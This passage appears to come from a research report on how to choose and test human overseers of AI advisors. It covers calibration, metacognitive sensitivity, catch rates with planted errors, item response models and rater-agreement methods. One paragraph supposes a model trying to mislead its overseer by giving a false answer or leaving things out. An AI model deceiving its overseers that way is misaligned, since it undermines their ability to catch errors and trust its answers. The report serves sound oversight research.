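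Complacency is a tendency to stop monitoring a system because it usually works. Questionnaires on it include statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." A complacent overseer would judge nearly all of a strong advisor's answers correctly but miss the few errors she is there to catch. The lower use of evidence among trusting people supports this only indirectly, because trust in a system and unwillingness to monitor it are different attitudes.

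In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 participants kept a moving circle on target while an automated detector warned them of threats in drone photographs. They decided whether to accept the detector's verdict or briefly leave the tracking task to look at the photographs. The detector was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

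Chung and Yang sorted the participants into three groups. Some adjusted their trust in line with the evidence, some had trust that swung widely, and some, whom the researchers call disbelievers, trusted the detector very little throughout. Disbelievers were less likely than the others to accept its verdict without looking. They also tended to be more neurotic, meaning more prone to worry and negative moods, and to expect less from technology.

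Looking at the photographs helps an overseer tell correct answers from wrong ones, so distrust can help an overseer who has a good check. But checking takes time, and nearly all of it would be wasted on a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time. When no useful check exists, distrust only makes the overseer reject more answers.

### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To measure them, they ask people to rate how well short descriptions, such as "is talkative" for extraversion, apply to them. Openness is the trait most likely to matter for oversight because, according to *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), it is the only one that reliably predicts scores on tests of critical thinking. However, these tests measure general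 skill with arguments and don't test whether someone can judge an advisor who knows more than they do.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, had 1,258 people create advertisements with an AI agent. More open people produced better text, and more extraverted people produced worse text. Conscientious and agreeable people reported better teamwork with the AI, but these traits didn't predict better advertisements. An overseer's sense of how well she works with a model may therefore be a poor guide to her results. However, the participants were making advertisements rather than judging an AI's answers, so these findings may not apply to oversight.

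The results for extraversion don't form a consistent pattern. Extraversion was associated with worse text in Ju and Aral's experiment, slightly better weighting of advice in Introzzi's, and widely swinging trust in Chung and Yang's. Each study used a different task and outcome, so all three results could be right, but together they give no reason to prefer extraverts or introverts.

Agreeableness seems to affect mainly the threshold. In Introzzi's data, agreeable people underweighted advice less, which helps with a good advisor but could hurt with a misleading one. Introzzi also found that people high in vulnerable narcissism weighted advice better, while those high in grandiose narcissism weighted it worse. These findings are weak grounds for selecting anyone, since the analysis tested more than a dozen traits on 82 people and a few links could easily appear by chance.

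In the table, "unclear" means that no comparison of the advisor's accuracy with people's unaided accuracy is available.

| Trait | Sample | Outcome | Size of effect | Was the advisor stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Students in three experiments (Jones and colleagues) | Persuasion by the advisor | 3.9 points less per standard deviation | More capable, but argued for assigned answers |
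| Need for cognition | Adults using AI on set tasks (*The efficiency-gain illusion*) | Choosing to use AI | Not significant | Unclear |
| Numeracy | 192 adults (Recchia and colleagues) | Accuracy with the model | Correlation 0.25; nothing in regression models | Yes, 75% against 55% |
| Syllogistic reasoning | Same 192 adults | Accuracy with the model | Correlation 0.15; nothing in regression models | Yes |
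| Cognitive reflection | Same 192 adults | Accuracy with the model | Not significant | Yes |
| Fluid intelligence | 82 adults (Introzzi) | Closeness to the ideal weight | Correlation 0.23 | One of two agents |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Same 82 adults | Closeness to the ideal weight | Not significant | One of two agents |
| Buckpassing | 810 volunteers (Mei and colleagues) | Looking at the AI's verdict | 33% for high scorers, 25% for low | No, 60% against about 70% |
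| Vigilance | Same 810 volunteers | Time on explanations | About 1.2 seconds more per standard deviation | No |
| Trust in AI | Three experiments (Shaw and Nave) | Resisting faulty answers | 64% less per standard deviation | Barely, 50% against 46% |
| Neuroticism | 130 adults (Chung and Yang) | Type of trust in the detector | Higher among disbelievers | Unclear |
| Openness | 1,258 adults (Ju and Aral) | Quality of advertising text | Higher | Not applicable; joint production |

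## Knowing one's own limits and modelling the advisor

When an overseer and an advisor disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them is right, and the overseer should side with whichever is more likely to be. She needs to know how reliable her own judgment and the advisor's are on that question, which a questionnaire about her general habits of thought doesn't measure.

### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

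Overall confidence is how sure a person is on average. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches her accuracy, so a well-calibrated person is right 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 two-option questions and get 60 right. Each claims to be 95 per cent sure of 20 answers and 51 per cent sure of the other 80, so their average confidence is about 60 per cent, the same as their accuracy. Anna is right on 12 of the 20 answers she is sure of and 48 of the rest, which is 60 per cent of each group. Ben is right on 19 of his 20 and 41 of the rest. Ben can therefore use his confidence to judge which of his answers to trust, while Anna cannot.

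A person can be well calibrated without being sensitive, or the reverse. If Anna got 60 per cent of her answers right and said she was 60 per cent sure of each one, she would be perfectly calibrated but have no idea which ones were right. If Ben said he was 100 per cent sure where he now says 95, and 90 per cent sure where he now says 51, he would be badly overconfident, but his sensitivity wouldn't change because he would still be surer of the same answers.

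*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) measures sensitivity by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Anna's AUC is 0.5, so her confidence gives no information about which of her answers are right. Ben's is about 0.65. Someone who was always more confident in right answers than in wrong ones would have an AUC of 1.

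### Following one's own view when confident

Suppose Anna and Ben now get an advisor that is right 75 per cent of the time, whatever the question. Each keeps their own answer on the 20 questions they are sure of and takes the advisor's answer on the other 80. The advisor gets 60 of those 80 right, so Anna ends with 72 right answers (12 + 60) and Ben with 79 (19 + 60). Each would have got 75 by always taking the advisor's answer. The rule raises Ben's score and lowers Anna's, although they know the same amount and are equally confident.

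In general,

gain over deference = share of questions she is sure of × (her accuracy on them − the advisor's accuracy on them)

Ben gains 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.75), or 4 percentage points. He would gain nothing with an advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time, and would lose 0.8 points with one that is right 99 per cent of the time. He could keep only the answers he is surest of, but there would be fewer of them, and he would have to distinguish answers he gets right 99.5 per cent of the time from those he gets right 97 per cent of the time.

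The formula uses the advisor's accuracy on the questions Ben is sure of, which may be higher than its average because easy questions are often easy for everyone. If the 75 per cent advisor gets 19 of the 20 questions Ben is sure of right and 56 of the other 80, Ben gains nothing from the rule, even though he is far more accurate on those 20 than the advisor is on average.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, describe a variant in which the final answer comes from the person or the AI, whichever is more confident. This variant also needs good calibration, because an overconfident person will overrule the AI too often. But an organisation can correct for poor calibration using its records. If an overseer is right on 80 per cent of the answers she calls 95 per cent sure, it can treat her 95 as an 80. It can't correct Anna's ratings, because they contain no information to recover, so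 sensitivity matters more than calibration when choosing people.

A person can add to a stronger AI's answers only by using information that varies from question to question. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a rule for combining a person's and an AI's answers generally can't beat both of them if it uses only their overall accuracy. When the AI is stronger, such a rule amounts to deferring to it.

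### How well people know when they are right

Fernandes and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants with AI had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each problem. They rated their confidence in every answer and at the end guessed how many they had got right. In the second experiment, the researchers also offered a bonus for guessing accurately and added a group without AI.

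| Group | Participants | Right answers | Own guess | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with GPT-4o | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, with GPT-4o | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 0.61 |

The rule of following oneself when confident depends on how well people can judge their unaided answers, so the last row matters most. An AUC of 0.61 isn't much lower than Ben's, but it would make the rule nearly useless here. The participants were right on about 49 per cent of the problems, and GPT-4o alone on 68 per cent. If GPT-4o is equally accurate on all the problems, and people's confidence in right and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a typical participant should prefer her own answer on only about 2 per cent of the problems. This would raise her accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point compared with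 always deferring to GPT-4o.

An organisation could still benefit if some people were much more sensitive than average, but these experiments can't show whether some people know their own limits better than others. AUCs varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12. With only 20 questions per person, chance alone would produce about that much spread even if everyone were equally sensitive. In the first experiment, 36 people had an AUC no better than guessing, which is also about what chance would produce.

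Sensitivity may be higher on other tasks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.75 for people without AI and 0.70 for people with an ordinary AI assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice might also help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people have to learn when to rely on themselves and when on the AI, and that feedback helps them do so. Short experiments may therefore underestimate what an experienced overseer can do.

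### Whether AI makes people overestimate themselves

Participants who used GPT-4o overestimated their scores by about 4 points out of 20, but AI may not be the cause. In the second experiment, which had its own comparison group, people without AI also overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The first experiment did find a larger bias among AI users, but only relative to an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems alone.

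AI changed who overestimated their performance. Without it, the results showed the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which weak performers overestimate themselves most, partly because they judge their own performance less precisely. When participants used GPT-4o, Fernandes and colleagues no longer found this difference in precision in their statistical model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) interprets the result as AI separating how well people perform from how well they think they perform. Participants' guesses correlated with their scores at only about 0.3, so an organisation can learn little from asking people how well they did with an AI.

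Participants in the first experiment also misjudged GPT-4o. They thought it would have solved about 17.7 of the problems on its own, when its real average was 13.65. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, compared with an average of 9.45 in the earlier sample. So they overestimated the AI by about 4 problems and themselves by about 2. Much of their apparent overconfidence in their own work may have been overconfidence in the advisor.

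In both experiments, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2. They also had lower AUCs in the second experiment (a correlation of −0.21), although there was no significant link in the first. Both correlations are small, and people who overrate their scores may also overrate their technical knowledge. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

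Self-rated metacognition doesn't seem useful. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills and metacognition predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on a science task.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, by contrast, 704 people underestimated their scores on a six-question final test by between half a question and one question. Working with AI therefore doesn't always lead people to overestimate their scores, and whether it does may depend on how hard the test is.

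### Whether feedback and advice change self-knowledge

Cau and Spano tested whether people can learn to be better calibrated. In their first experiment, 128 people made 20 predictions about other people's incomes and learned after each one whether they had been right. About 91 per cent were overconfident, and fewer than 1 per cent were underconfident. In the second, 159 people did the same exercise, received feedback on their calibration, and then made 20 more predictions with or without AI. The feedback alone improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

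Participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's became better calibrated, but mainly because they copied the AI's predictions and confidence. Someone who adopts a well-calibrated advisor's confidence will look well calibrated without knowing any more about her own limits. An organisation should therefore measure calibration on answers people give alone. People with a high need for cognition thought more highly of their own skills but were no more accurate.

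Knowing one's limits should help an overseer notice what an advisor has left out. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* tested this by asking people to plan events such as a camping trip and offering them advice from GPT-4. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from the advice. In the first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see the advice. The missing step appeared in 15 per cent of the plans by people who asked for advice and 30 per cent of the plans by those who didn't.

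Those who asked for advice may already have been worse planners, so in the second experiment the researchers decided at random which of 300 people would see it, and also removed more steps. People who saw the advice supplied 18 per cent of the missing steps, compared with 25 per cent for those who didn't, which shows that the advice itself made people overlook things. The advice also made their plans more complete overall, so they had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

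In both experiments, people's confidence in the AI was unrelated to whether they supplied the missing steps. Confidence in their own planning was also unrelated in the first experiment, but slightly helpful in the second. The more confident people in the second experiment may have been better planners, in which case their confidence reflected skill at the task more than skill at checking.

### What an overseer gains from knowing where the advisor fails

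An overseer who doesn't know the answer herself can still help if she knows which of the advisor's answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose an advisor answers 1,000 questions and makes 50 mistakes, 32 of them on 100 questions of one unusual kind. If the overseer recognises those 100 questions and passes them to a specialist who gets 90 right, the total number of mistakes falls to 28.

People can form such a picture when the advisor's strengths are easy to see. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, asked people to estimate how many objects were in a jar. Stacked disks are easier to count from the side, while cylinders are easier to count from above. When 200 people chose which of two views would give the better estimate, their choices agreed well with the views that had produced smaller errors in an earlier test.

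Another 275 people made an estimate, learned an advisor's estimate and the angle from which the advisor had seen the jar, and revised their own. The researchers told 75 of them that the advisor was an AI, though every estimate came from a person. Participants gave the advice more weight when the advisor's view was better than theirs. The comparison between the two views predicted this weighting better than either view alone, for every shape and for both kinds of advisor. People still favoured their own estimates overall, but less so when they thought the advisor was an AI.

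An overseer can't see a language model's point of view in this way, so she has to guess what it has learned. People's guesses about AI are often too simple. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI.

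Participants who never learned the real scores expected other people to beat them by 0.8 points and the AI to beat them by 3.0. The researchers had matched the AI systems to human players in each subject, so the expected gap between the AI and other people did not exist. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less between subjects than a person's. An overseer who believes this has little reason to look for the advisor's weak subjects, and would miss the unusual hundred questions in the example. People have used AI far more since then, and their expectations may have changed.

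### Solo ability and collaborative ability

The jar and trivia experiments measured what people do on average. The main source of evidence that some people work with AI better than others is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025). It analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions alone and with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Raw scores mix up a person's ability with the difficulty of the questions, so Riedl and Weidmann used an item response model, which estimates the two together. In simplified form, it has one equation for each setting:

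log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer with AI = collaborative ability + the AI's contribution − difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong, so 0 means a 50 per cent chance of being right and 1 means about 73 per cent. On a question with a difficulty of 1, someone with a solo ability of 0 has log-odds of −1, or a 27 per cent chance of answering correctly. If her collaborative ability and the AI's contribution add up to 1.5, her log-odds with the AI are 0.5, or a 62 per cent chance.

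Working with an AI seems to take more than the ability people use alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that separate ability scores for working alone and working with an AI predicted people's answers better than a single score for both. The improvement was about five times the margin of statistical uncertainty. People who did better alone still did best overall with the AI, but those who did worse alone gained most from it.

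Collaborative ability correlated with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI but not alone. General intelligence or diligence probably doesn't explain this, since either should have helped people working alone too. However, in Westby and Riedl (2023), *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, a measure of theory of mind taken from the chats of 145 people in human-only teams predicted individual as well as team performance.

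Riedl and Rosas also report that people with no measured theory of mind got no benefit from the AI. The estimated benefit was −0.07, but the plausible range ran from −0.84 to 0.70. The data therefore don't rule out a benefit close to 0.80, the average for all users on questions the AI couldn't solve alone.

### Whether good collaborators catch errors

Working well with a cooperative model is a different skill from detecting a wrong answer. Suppose an AI would normally get 75 of 100 questions right. Carla explains each problem so well that it gets 85 right, and she accepts every answer. Dan asks plain questions, so the AI gets 75 right, but he corrects 15 of the 25 wrong answers and changes only 5 right answers to wrong ones. Both end with 85, so a model of joint performance would assign them the same collaborative ability. If they had to judge answers that someone else had obtained from the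 AI, Carla would score 75 and Dan 85.

Some of Riedl and Weidmann's evidence suggests that perspective-taking makes people more like Carla. When a person's perspective-taking rose or fell during the task, the quality of the AI's responses changed too. We would expect this if people with this skill explain their problems better, but it doesn't show that they are better at noticing a bad response.

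Results on the questions the AI couldn't solve alone suggest that they may also have some of Dan's skill. People did better on these questions with the AI than without it, so they can't just have been copying answers it already had. Those who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more on the ones the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80). But a model that fails a question in a standard test may answer it correctly once a user has explained it differently, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did in Recchia and colleagues' first study.

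Riedl and Weidmann also compared people using AI with people working alone. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the smaller model raised it by 23. These gains are large, but an overseer has to improve on what the AI would achieve without her. *ChatBench*, which turned exam questions into conversations between people and models, found that a model's accuracy on its own is a poor predictor of how accurate people are when they use it. The user therefore affects the result and can make it worse.

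Perspective-taking could matter more when a model is trying to mislead. Theory of mind can help an overseer ask what the model would gain from a false answer or what it might be leaving out. But an overseer who is good at cooperating may instead give the model the benefit of the doubt. Riedl and Weidmann's models had no instructions to deceive anyone, so the results can't show which tendency would be stronger.

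### Which ability has the best claim

Metacognitive sensitivity is the most directly relevant to oversight, because it helps an overseer recognise when her judgement should prevail over the advisor's. It is most valuable when the advisor is only moderately better than she is, or when she knows things it doesn't. With a much stronger advisor, even an overseer with high metacognitive sensitivity will rarely be confident enough to overrule it.

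For that case, an accurate picture of where the advisor fails is more likely to matter, because an overseer can act on it by checking an answer or passing the question on. The evidence for this is weaker than the argument, since none of these experiments measured how well people could predict a stronger model's mistakes and tested whether the best predictors caught more of them. Perspective-taking might help people form such a picture, but so far researchers have linked it only to getting better results from a cooperative model.

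Neither high confidence nor a high opinion of one's own AI skills is by itself a qualification for overseeing a model. To find out whether a candidate understands a model's limits, an organisation should have her predict which of its answers are wrong and check her predictions against the correct answers.

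## How to measure an overseer

The most direct way to find out whether someone can oversee a model is to have her judge a set of its answers that the tester already knows to be right or wrong. Traits such as numeracy and need for cognition predict how well she will do too weakly to replace this test.

Suppose a company tests a candidate on 200 yes-or-no questions about contracts. It has the right answer to each question, along with a model's answer and reasons. Half of the model's answers are wrong, either because the model made a mistake or because somebody changed a right answer to a wrong one. For each question, the candidate first gives her own answer and says how sure she is. She then reads the model's answer, makes whatever checks the real job would allow, and accepts or rejects it, again rating her confidence. She gets no feedback until the end. If she rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers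 and 20 of the 100 right ones, her catch rate is 60 per cent and her false override rate is 20 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The tester can also see how she would do with a higher threshold for rejecting answers by counting only the rejections she was very sure of.

It is worth asking the overseer what is wrong with each answer she rejects, because a person who rejects answers freely will catch many errors by accident. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of code for computer hardware. One of them labelled 74 per cent of the faulty designs as faulty but named the actual fault in only 41 per cent.

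The tester's own answers need checking too. Of the 120 designs Mahmud initially counted as faulty, six worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half the errors that the reviewers seemed to have missed.

### How common the planted errors should be

A test in which half the answers are wrong is efficient, but people behave differently when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of the cases, and the 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers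 missed in the clinic were found by all six in that session.

The two settings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew that the session was a study. But laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

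Evans and colleagues think that rarity mainly raises people's threshold for reporting a cancer. If so, a test in which errors are common can give a fair estimate of discrimination but will overestimate the catch rate. The candidate with a d′ of 1.1 caught 60 per cent of the errors in her test. In a job where errors are rare, she might become cautious enough to override only 2 per cent of right answers, and would then catch about 17 per cent of wrong ones. The company has to plant errors in her daily work, a few at a time, to learn her catch rate there.

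Airports test their security officers every day by projecting stored X-ray images of guns and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and recording whether the officers notice them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Officers at the airport in the study found 88 per cent of the projected threats.

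Some of those threats were easy to recognise as fakes. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34 per cent looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto bags. An officer could therefore raise her score by learning to spot bad editing. An overseer could likewise raise hers by learning to spot changes in style, if planted errors differ in style from the text around them.

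Planting errors may also change the performance it measures. Airport officers learn immediately when they have found a planted threat. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies whether planted targets with feedback help people find rare targets. An employer would welcome that effect, but the scores might not hold if the employer stopped planting errors, because they would come from overseers who expected them.

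### Why the first answer matters

An overseer who accepts a right answer may have recognised that it was right, or she may simply have agreed with it from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by recording the person's own answer first and counting only the cases where she and the AI disagree. They use two measures:

relative AI reliance = share of cases in which she switched to the AI's right answer, out of those where she was wrong and the AI was right

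relative self-reliance = share of cases in which she kept her own right answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose Eva and Finn each answer 100 two-option questions alone and get 60 right, while their advisor gets 75 right. Each of them disagrees with the advisor on 45 questions, and the advisor is right on 30 of those. On the other 55, they agree with the advisor and keep their answers, 45 of which are right.

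| | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advisor was right | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Kept own answer when the advisor was wrong | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 20% | 80% |
| Final right answers | 75 | 75 |

Eva and Finn both end with the score they would have got by always deferring, but Finn is much better at telling good advice from bad. On the questions where they disagreed with the advisor, his d′ is about 1.1 and Eva's is about 0.4. A company that looked only at final accuracy would miss this difference, because Finn keeps his own answer too readily. If both learned to use the best threshold, Finn would score about 78 and Eva would still score about 75.

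Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance mean little separately. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Participants who received the advice without explanations gave up their own answer in 28 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 72 per cent) and 30 per cent of those where it was right (a relative AI reliance of 30 per cent), so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. The researchers nevertheless read the self-reliance score as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI gave up their own answer in 31 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and 39 per cent of those where it was right, a small sign that they could tell the difference.

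The two measures leave out cases in which the overseer and the AI first made the same mistake. If she then checks the AI's answer and rejects it, she has done what an overseer should do, but only the ordinary catch rate counts it. A tester should therefore report the ordinary catch rate alongside the two measures. If the overseer will normally see the AI's answer first, some of the test questions should also show it first.

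### How many errors a test needs

Telling a good overseer from a mediocre one takes more errors than most experiments include. Suppose one person's true catch rate is 60 per cent and another's is 40. The tester wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, the number of errors each person has to see is

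n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here this is (1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.693)² ÷ 0.04, or about 97.

If a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, each person must judge about 1,940 of its ordinary answers to see 97 errors. At seven minutes per answer, the pace in the GPT-3.5 study, that would take more than five working weeks. If half of the answers are wrong, 194 are enough, and the test takes about 23 hours. Distinguishing 60 per cent from 50 per cent requires about four times as many errors.

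Each participant in the GPT-3.5 study saw one question that the model initially got wrong, and each freelancer who checked GPT-4's answers saw about 12. Schemmer and colleagues gave each person eight pieces of wrong advice, but relative self-reliance counts only the roughly four cases where the person's initial answer was right. These experiments can compare groups, but each person saw too few AI errors for the results to rank individuals.

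### Item response models

Candidates who judge different answers are hard to compare, because one may get harder errors than another. An item response model like the one Riedl and Weidmann used can allow for this:

log-odds of catching an error = ability − difficulty

Suppose one candidate catches half of a set of errors with a difficulty of 1, and another catches 60 per cent of a set with a difficulty of 0. The first has an estimated ability of 1 and the second about 0.4, although the second caught a larger share. The model can put all the errors on the same scale only if the sets overlap or enough people judge errors from both. The tester can then keep adding new questions and retire old ones that candidates may have heard about.

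The model is also useful for choosing which errors to include. If a candidate has probability p of catching an error, her response to it provides information in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so an error she has an even chance of catching provides about as much information as five that she has a 95 per cent chance of catching.

But an item response model still gives imprecise estimates when the test is short. With ten errors whose difficulty exactly matches a person's ability, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.63, while the difference in ability between someone who catches 40 per cent of them and someone who catches 60 per cent is 0.81. With 97 such errors, the standard error falls to 0.20. The tester also has to model how often each person rejects right answers, or people who reject answers readily will seem more able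 than they are.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose candidates catch 50 per cent of errors on average, their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each candidate judges 20 errors. Luck then adds variation with a standard deviation of about 11 points to the scores. Someone who scores 70 per cent is probably both good and lucky, and the best estimate of her true rate is about 59 per cent. If she had judged 97 errors, the estimate would be about 66 per cent. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, even if nothing about them has changed.

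A company that picks its top scorers should therefore expect them to do worse at work than they did on the test. If it retrains its lowest scorers, they will probably do better next time even if the training was useless. To find out how good the chosen overseers are, it should choose them using one set of questions and measure them on another.

Regression to the mean can also produce a false link between skill and benefit from AI. In the chest X-ray study, bad luck without AI could make a radiologist look unskilled and also make the gain from AI look large. When the researchers used the same cases to measure both, each extra point of error without AI appeared to add 0.357 points to the gain, a highly significant result. A hospital could have concluded that it should give AI to its weakest radiologists first.

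The link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured skill and gain on separate cases, a method called split sampling.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this requires an answer key, which many questions lack. The simplest substitute is agreement with other raters. If raters are better than chance and make mistakes independently, the majority will usually be right, and someone who often disagrees with it is probably a poor judge.

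Raters seldom make mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula, in which k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

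Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between four and six independent judges. But the right answer to each item was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as correct, and the estimate can't measure how often that happens.

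Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a better way to use disagreement. Their method estimates how often different raters made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true facts. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's. It uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates for each kind of answer, then improves the guess by giving better raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. On yes-or-no questions, a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets slightly more weight than five raters combined who are each right 60 per cent of the time and all disagree with her.

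*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that this model assumes raters' judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose five people judge 100 answers. Four of them learned the same outdated rule of contract law, which makes them all wrong on the same 20 answers, and the fifth is right every time. The method will rate the four as perfect and estimate that the fifth is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so it will rank the best overseer last. If the fifth had learned the outdated rule too, all five would appear perfect.

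On Kohli's main set of items, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote. On another set, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly better than the majority. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a related method called GLAD, which gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. This helps when some items are harder than others, but an item that everyone gets wrong in the same way will look easy.

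*JABER* (2026) treats agreement between raters as evidence that either the answer is right or the raters share a bias, and updates the probability of each explanation as more judgements come in. This is more realistic than assuming that the raters' errors are independent. But more judgements can help distinguish the two explanations only if they come from people or models that are unlikely to share the bias.

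Overseers of a strong model can make the same mistakes because they all read the same persuasive explanation. A tester can reduce this problem by having some raters answer the question without seeing the model's answer, though this won't correct misconceptions that the raters all learned at school.

### Consistency as a substitute for accuracy

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which Weiss and Shanteau proposed in 2003, doesn't compare a person with anyone else. It relies on the idea that a good judge treats different cases differently and treats the same case the same way each time:

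index = variation between different cases ÷ variation between repeats of the same case

Suppose an overseer rates how likely each of three answers is to be wrong, from 0 to 100, and later rates them again without realising she has seen them before. If she gives the first answer 10 and then 20, the second 50 and then 40, and the third 90 both times, the index is about 86. If she instead gives the first 40 and then 60, the second 50 and then 40, and the third 60 and then 50, the index is 0.5, because her ratings vary more between the two occasions than between the answers.

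The index does reflect accuracy somewhat. Researchers tested it on two tasks with known answers, using 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 12 golfers putting at targets. Rankings by the index correlated moderately with rankings by accuracy (0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers). Closeness to the group's average did better for the golfers (0.89), presumably because they were skilled and all aiming at the same targets.

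The index has a serious weakness for oversight, because someone who consistently follows a bad rule will get an excellent score. The rule could be to reject every long answer and accept every short one, or to believe every answer that sounds confident. A low score is a good reason to doubt an overseer, but a high score shows only that she is consistent, and some of that consistency may come from recognising repeated answers and remembering what she said about them.

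### Borrowing an answer key from experts

The most informative test uses questions that an expert can answer but the overseer can't. Bowman and colleagues used this design, which is called sandwiching. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such questions to test whether an oversight method helps non-experts. The same questions can test individual overseers. A company could have lawyers judge a model's answers about surgery, mark their judgments with a surgeon's help, and see which lawyers do well without subject knowledge.

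Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training ended. The tester then knows the result, but the model doesn't, and neither does a candidate who hasn't followed the field.

Unlike the other methods, these tests can reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, unless the experts share it too. But they cover only questions that people have answered, and a lawyer who is good at checking claims about surgery may lose that advantage on questions that no surgeon can settle.

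| Method | What it needs | Result when all raters share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | Several raters per answer | The mistake counts as correct |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Several raters per answer | The mistake counts as correct |
| Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index | Repeated answers | No effect on the score |
| Expert answer key | Experts who know more than the candidates | The test reveals it, unless the experts share it |

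### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

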